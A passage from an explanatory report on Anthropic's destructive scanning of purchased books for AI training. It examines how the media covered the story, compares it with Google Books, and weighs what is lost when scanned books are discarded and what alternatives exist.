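A more serious problem was that some coverage treated different companies as one. *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them* (Midlane, 2026) opens by saying that the world's biggest AI companies are buying antiquarian books "en masse", but the Anthropic documents it cites don't show this. Its subheading also presents a reworded version of the secrecy memo as a direct quotation. The text of *AI Companies Are Buying Rare Books Only To Destroy Them* (Greenbaum, 2026) is more cautious than its headline and treats the AI companies' role in the bulk orders as a theory.

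TechRadar's *A cultural crime against humanity?* made the most extreme claim, saying in its headline that AI firms destroy "ultra-rare" books "so nobody else can read them". No document or witness supports that motive. Anthropic's contractors cut up books because loose pages are quick to scan.

### Comparisons with Google Books

In June 2025, Ars Technica contrasted Anthropic's project with Google Books, saying that Google had used a patented camera process that left books whole and had returned them to the libraries. NDTV repeated the comparison. It is broadly correct, but it makes Google's care sound like a matter of principle, when Google had to return the books because they belonged to the libraries.

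The Washington Post connected Project Panama to Google Books through Tom Turvey, who had worked on both. The copyright blog TechnoLlama made the same connection but got the order of events wrong. Anthropic downloaded the pirated books first, in 2021 and 2022, and Turvey contacted the publishers after it hired him. TechnoLlama wrote that Anthropic talked to publishers before hiring Turvey and used pirated books at some point.

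Turvey had run Google's partnerships, not its scanning stations, so his career doesn't show that Anthropic was copying Google. He brought Anthropic experience in obtaining books on a vast scale, but the company scanned them using the opposite method to Google's.

People discussing the story online also suggested that Google's court victory had made Anthropic's possible. The Google ruling supported the part of Alsup's reasoning about searchable text, but he also relied heavily on the fact that Anthropic destroyed its paper copies, which Google did not do.

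### Why people reacted differently

Google's project also had many opponents. Authors and publishers sued within a year of the announcement, and the head of the French national library wanted Europe to build a rival. They objected mainly to copying without permission and to an American company's influence over culture, whereas the loudest complaint in 2026 was that Anthropic had destroyed the physical books.

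No poll seems to have asked people to compare the two projects, so any explanation for the difference relies on indirect evidence.

| Possible reason | Google Books | Project Panama | Evidence that it affected the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Announced in 2004 with its library partners, after two years of private work | Came to light through a lawsuit | Critics constantly quote the memo, but it was public for six months before the largest wave |
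| Who benefits | Anyone can search the books | Only Anthropic's staff can use the scans | Some critics raise it; few headlines do |
| Fate of the books | Returned to libraries | Discarded | Strong: it dominates the headlines, and people in the industry expected it to look bad |
| The technology | A search engine | An AI model | Plausible from critics' language, but untested |

The destruction of the books is the explanation for the anger with the most evidence. ISBNdb warned potential clients about this reaction, and some Anthropic staff had the same worry. There is also an earlier example that didn't involve AI. In 2001 the novelist Nicholson Baker attacked libraries in *Double Fold* for cutting up bound newspapers to microfilm them. Bruggeman cites the book to show that such panics are not new, but it also shows that cutting up old paper can anger people regardless of who does it.

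In July 2026, booksellers had strange orders to talk about, and social media posts began describing "less common" books as antiques and last surviving copies. Earlier reports can't explain the timing of the reaction, because Ars Technica had put the destruction in a headline in June 2025 and the Post had quoted the memo in January 2026. The new part of the story had the least evidence, but it may well have done the most to spread it.

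Anthropic's secrecy probably made people more willing to believe the worst. When Google announced its project, it named five famous libraries, and anyone could ask a librarian what had happened to the books. Anthropic published no list of titles, so people who suspected it of shredding rare books couldn't check. Google's secrecy about its scanning machines seems to have bothered very few people, perhaps because they could see the books return to the libraries.

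The difference between private and public use is harder to judge. A person who disliked Google's scanning could still search for a phrase and find a useful book. Anthropic trained models on some of its scans, so its users get something too, but they can't look up a page. People may forgive a company more readily when they can see what they are getting, though this is conjecture.

Commentators most readily explain the reaction by attitudes to AI. That explanation is difficult to separate from the others because Anthropic's project was also secret, private and destructive. A recent lawsuit against Google doesn't separate them either. Tom's Hardware reports that a group of publishers sued Google for allegedly using millions of copyrighted books to develop Gemini, its AI model. Their complaint isn't about destroyed books, but publishers also sued Google over book search in 2005, when few of them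 were thinking about AI.

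## What is lost when scanned books are discarded, and who can use the scans

Destroying a scanned book doesn't always destroy knowledge, though much of the anger about Project Panama in 2026 came from the belief that it does. The loss depends on how rare the book is and who can read the scan. The words in a common paperback survive in thousands of other copies, but if a company cuts up a book that hardly anyone owns and keeps the scan to itself, readers lose one of the few copies even though the company still has the text.

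| Book | What cutting destroys | Harm to the record of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A bestseller with hundreds of thousands of copies | One of many identical objects | Practically none |
| An out-of-print monograph with a few dozen copies left | One of the few copies that readers can still find | Small for one copy, but it adds up if several companies each want one |
| A copy with an owner's notes or an unusual binding | Evidence that no other copy contains | Permanent, even if the text is common |

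Some critics of the project don't mind the loss of common books. Nelson, in *Panama should be associated with happy thoughts and shady hats*, calls it "no big deal" and objects only to destroying books that are out of print or hard to find.

Suppose a monograph has 60 copies in libraries and 12 for sale online. If one company buys a copy and cuts it up, a researcher can still buy one of the other 11. If ten companies each do this, only two are left for sale and the price probably rises. The text isn't in danger yet because the libraries still have their copies, but its survival now depends on what they keep.

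A copy can also matter when its text is common. Historians trace who owned a book through bookplates, signatures, library stamps and booksellers' pencilled codes, according to SmarterArticles. It cites guidance from the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions that the physical book carries evidence a digital copy can't. A signature might show that a scientist owned a rival's book before publishing a similar idea.

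A scan can record some of this, such as a signature on the title page, but not the sewing or the binding. Bookplates are usually on the inside of a hardback's front cover, and Anthropic's PDFs included covers only for paperbacks, so Anthropic probably has no image of most of the bookplates its contractors threw away.

It can take years for anyone to notice that a copy is special. The University of Colorado's librarians learned that they had the editors' own set of a Victorian periodical only because someone asked about a volume they had sent to Google. If Google had cut up that volume, the notes in its margins might have survived as images, but the librarians would have had nothing to move to the rare books collection.

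A low-quality scan is also a poor substitute for lost paper. Scanning at 300 dots per inch is usually enough for OCR, but US federal guidelines recommend at least 400 for archival material. The resolution of Anthropic's scans isn't public, so it's unclear whether a library would accept them as preservation copies.

### Were rare books destroyed?

*AI Companies Destroy Rare Books for Model Training*, another AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, blames AI companies including Anthropic for the loss of "irreplaceable cultural artifacts" but doesn't name any such artifact.

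The court record describes bulk purchases, often of used copies. In the order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup names only the plaintiffs' nine scanned titles, which don't indicate what the millions of others were.

The best evidence that Anthropic wanted scarcer books is Turvey's email about "less common" ones, and the company's denial covers only collectors' items. Anthropic very likely destroyed some books that were merely hard to find, because anyone who buys millions of different titles will end up with some obscure ones. Nobody has identified a collectors' item or the last copy of any title among the books it destroyed, but nobody outside the company can rule out either, because the list of titles is private.

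The 2026 reports are about other buyers or unidentified ones. *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* (Hyland, 2026) describes bulk orders that two Irish booksellers received from abroad, on subjects including farm tools in eighteenth-century Africa and marriage litigation in medieval England. Books like these are probably scarce, but we can't tell from the orders who placed them or what happened to the books.

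404 Media tracked a shipment of "rare books" to Amazon. The reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, later complained in the site's *Behind the Blog* that a viral post had misrepresented an earlier article about AI companies buying books and caused "a fair bit of confusion".

In the Boise State Public Radio interview *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (2026), Maiberg said the "rare" books are more likely to be studies of niche subjects, manuals for products that no longer exist, or self-published works than the first edition of *Oliver Twist* that people imagine.

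List (2026), in *AI Book Scanning*, thinks even this exaggerates the problem. The buyers order by ISBN, a numbering system too recent to cover medieval manuscripts. List adds that somebody is probably looking after any book from the past fifty years that is both rare and valuable, and that nobody has cared until now whether the almost worthless ones survive.

The point about dates is a good one for orders that really are by ISBN, but it doesn't cover everything that reaches the scanners. The Amazon worker whom Maiberg interviewed also saw stapled government papers once presented to the British Parliament. And an ISBN identifies an edition, not a copy, so a buyer who orders by number can't know whether a particular copy has a famous person's notes in it.

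List's second point depends on the price of a book being a good guide to whether it's worth keeping. Maiberg disagrees, because people don't know what they will find valuable in the future. A manual for a 1980s word processor is nearly worthless today, but a historian of office work might want one in 2080. That's a reason to make sure a few copies of each manual survive somewhere, though not to keep every copy.

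### Weeding, pulping and *Double Fold*

Libraries and publishers have long discarded books in huge numbers. Bruggeman quotes Matthew Battles, then a librarian at Harvard, who wrote about two decades ago that major libraries were "hemorrhaging books by the heap". They were selling or pulping millions of volumes, or moving them to remote warehouses. Publishers also pulp what List calls "vast quantities" of unsold new books. Neither Bruggeman nor List gives a yearly total, so it's hard to say how much Anthropic's millions of books add.

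Nicholson Baker gives one of the few figures in the preface to *Double Fold*, where he says the San Francisco Public Library sent a few hundred thousand books to a landfill after administrators found their new building was too small. If he means 300,000, about seven libraries would each have to discard that many to reach two million, the most Anthropic planned to scan in six months.

The practice continues. Liming, in *The End of Books*, an essay of May 2026, writes about a dumpster that arrived behind a university library.

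These examples show that destroying books is normal, but whether it does harm depends on what would otherwise have happened to the copy. Scanning a book that was headed for a landfill does no harm, but if a reader would eventually have bought the copy from a dealer, that reader loses it. Anthropic bought from companies that sell used books, so its purchases presumably included both kinds.

The closest precedent is the newspaper microfilming that Baker attacked, in which libraries also cut the bindings and photographed the pages, and they sent original copies to auction.

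But the libraries that microfilmed their newspapers had a good answer to Baker, which was that they kept the film and let readers use it. A reader could at least find out if a page was missing or illegible. Anthropic can't give the same answer, because only Anthropic can check its scans.

Publishers that pulp unsold stock make no new copy, though they normally still have the text. By this measure, Anthropic's scanning falls between microfilming and pulping, because it creates a new copy that the public can't use.

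### Who can use the scans

| What someone wants to do | Google's library scans | Anthropic's purchased scans |
|---|---|---|
| Find books that mention a person | Free search, usually with snippets | No search, though Claude may know something about the person |
| Read a copyrighted book despite being blind | The full text through HathiTrust, for people with a certified print disability | Not possible |
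| Replace a book that a library has lost | HathiTrust may have a file, but the courts didn't decide whether libraries may use it this way | Not possible |
| Read a book that is out of copyright | The whole book, free | Not possible |
| Train a different AI model | Almost a million out-of-copyright volumes from Harvard | Not possible |

The last use is recent, and it depended on Google's agreement to give the libraries copies of the scans of their books. According to *GRIN Transfer* (2025), a team at Harvard's law school library began by downloading the university's scans from Google. Libraries can also download corrected text and catalogue data whenever Google reprocesses the images with newer software.

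The team released the dataset in June 2025. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) reports that Harvard's Google collection came to 1,075,899 volumes, of which 983,004 had no known copyright. The public dataset contains the text of those volumes without known copyright, about 242 billion word fragments. The oldest books date from the fifteenth century, and the collection covers 254 languages, according to The Star's *AI chatbots need more books* (2025).

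Libraries in HathiTrust's Shared Print Program have promised to keep almost 18 million printed volumes for 25 years. As a result, about three-quarters of the books in HathiTrust's searchable digital collection also have a printed copy that a library has agreed to keep. If an emergency closes a member library, HathiTrust can temporarily let that library's users read digital copies of books the library owns.

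The public benefits from Anthropic's scans only through Claude, and only from the books that the engineers chose for training. Users can't open the scanned pages themselves. If a historian asks whether a 1983 engineering manual warned about a certain type of bolt, Claude might give the right answer, but the historian would still need to find a copy of the manual to check it.

Goldin's main argument against discarding is that if the only surviving copy of a text is in a system that outsiders can't consult, nobody can verify what it says, and people have to trust a summary. This is correct, but it applies only to last copies, and there is no known case of one being discarded. If a book is merely scarce, a historian can still check the summary against another copy, though this takes more effort and may require travel.

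Alsup approved the scans partly because nobody outside Anthropic could use them, so the company also has a legal reason to keep them private. That reason doesn't apply to books out of copyright, which in the United States, as of 2026, include anything published before 1931. Anthropic could put its scans of those books online without asking anyone, though it isn't known how many it has.

### Alternatives to discarding

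Critics have suggested several ways to get the text without losing the book. The simplest is a machine that turns the pages. Greenbaum names two already on sale, the Treventus ScanRobot and the Robo Scan line from SMA Australia.

Robots of this type reportedly reach 2,900 pages an hour. At that speed, two million 300-page books would take about 207,000 machine hours. About 140 robots could do the work in six months, running eight hours a day without a break. Real speeds would be lower, so a company might need twice as many, which would be expensive but possible. By comparison, the Amazon worker counted 20 to 25 scanners for loose sheets at the Las Vegas warehouse.

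The cost per book is harder to estimate. SmarterArticles reports that published prices range from about ten cents to £1.50 a page, with cut books near the bottom of the range and bound ones near the top. At the top price, a 300-page book would cost £450, but these are prices for ordinary customers. Google's estimated $16 a book is about five cents a page, even though its operators turned the pages by hand. If leaving the binding on added $10 a book, scanning two million books would cost an extra $20 million. That is a lot compared with the tens of millions Anthropic spent on its scanned collection, but small compared with a training budget.

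A less damaging scanner would save few books unless somebody wanted them afterwards. Two million books, each 2.5 centimetres thick, would fill 50 kilometres of shelves. Keeping them would also weaken the legal argument that each scan had replaced a book.

Nelson suggests selling the books back in batches, at a loss, to the companies that supplied them. This is legally riskier than storing them and might not save many books. Bruggeman, who used to resell books from library sales, listed a book only if it would fetch more than $7.50, and most wouldn't. At the Amazon warehouse, workers threw unwanted duplicates into boxes six or seven feet tall. They heard the duplicates were going back to the vendors, but one worker doubted anyone would sort through them.

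Donation has much the same legal problem, and libraries that are already weeding their shelves are unlikely to want two million used paperbacks.

A cheaper option is to check whether libraries have a book before cutting it up. Anthropic already had most of the information it needed in its own catalogue. It could have looked up each title in a shared library catalogue and set aside any book owned by fewer than, say, five libraries. Better still, it could have checked whether a library had promised to keep the book, as those in HathiTrust's programme have. Copyright doesn't prevent this. The buyer could resell a scarce book unscanned or pay to have it scanned carefully.

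The check would still miss some books, because library catalogues contain mistakes, older books have no ISBN to search for, and a database won't show that a particular copy has a signature on the title page. To find a signature, a person has to open the book, which takes perhaps a minute, or about 33,000 hours for two million books. Even so, a catalogue check would probably prevent more harm per dollar than any of the other proposals, because the money would go only towards books that are hard to replace.

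Anthropic could also deposit its scans with a library, which would keep them closed until the copyright ran out or every printed copy had disappeared. Storage would cost little. But Alsup's reasoning covered only scans that stayed in the company, so Anthropic would probably need permission from copyright owners, or a new law, to hand over scans of books still under copyright.

Publishing a list of the scanned titles would be much easier than publishing the scans, since a list doesn't reproduce the books. Librarians could then check it for scarce books. But Anthropic would be telling competitors what it has and, while it still faces lawsuits, telling authors whether it scanned their books.

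The last proposal is for companies to share the scans, so that they don't each have to cut up their own copy. Nelson wants Anthropic to license its collection to other AI developers and spend the fees on finding homes for the books. That would reduce the waste, but for copyrighted books it may be the hardest option to defend in court, because Anthropic would be selling copies of other people's work.

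Shared collections of out-of-copyright books already exist. OpenAI and Microsoft are working with Harvard's libraries (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI and Microsoft are teaming up with Harvard’s libraries*). *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes another training collection, which includes more than 130,000 books from the Library of Congress as well as English-language books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library.

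Harvard's dataset launched with a non-commercial licence, so a company couldn't simply download it and use it for a product. The age of the books is a bigger limitation. A model trained only on American books published before 1931 would have no information about transistors or the Second World War. Adding later books would mean paying for licences, which nobody can buy for orphan works.
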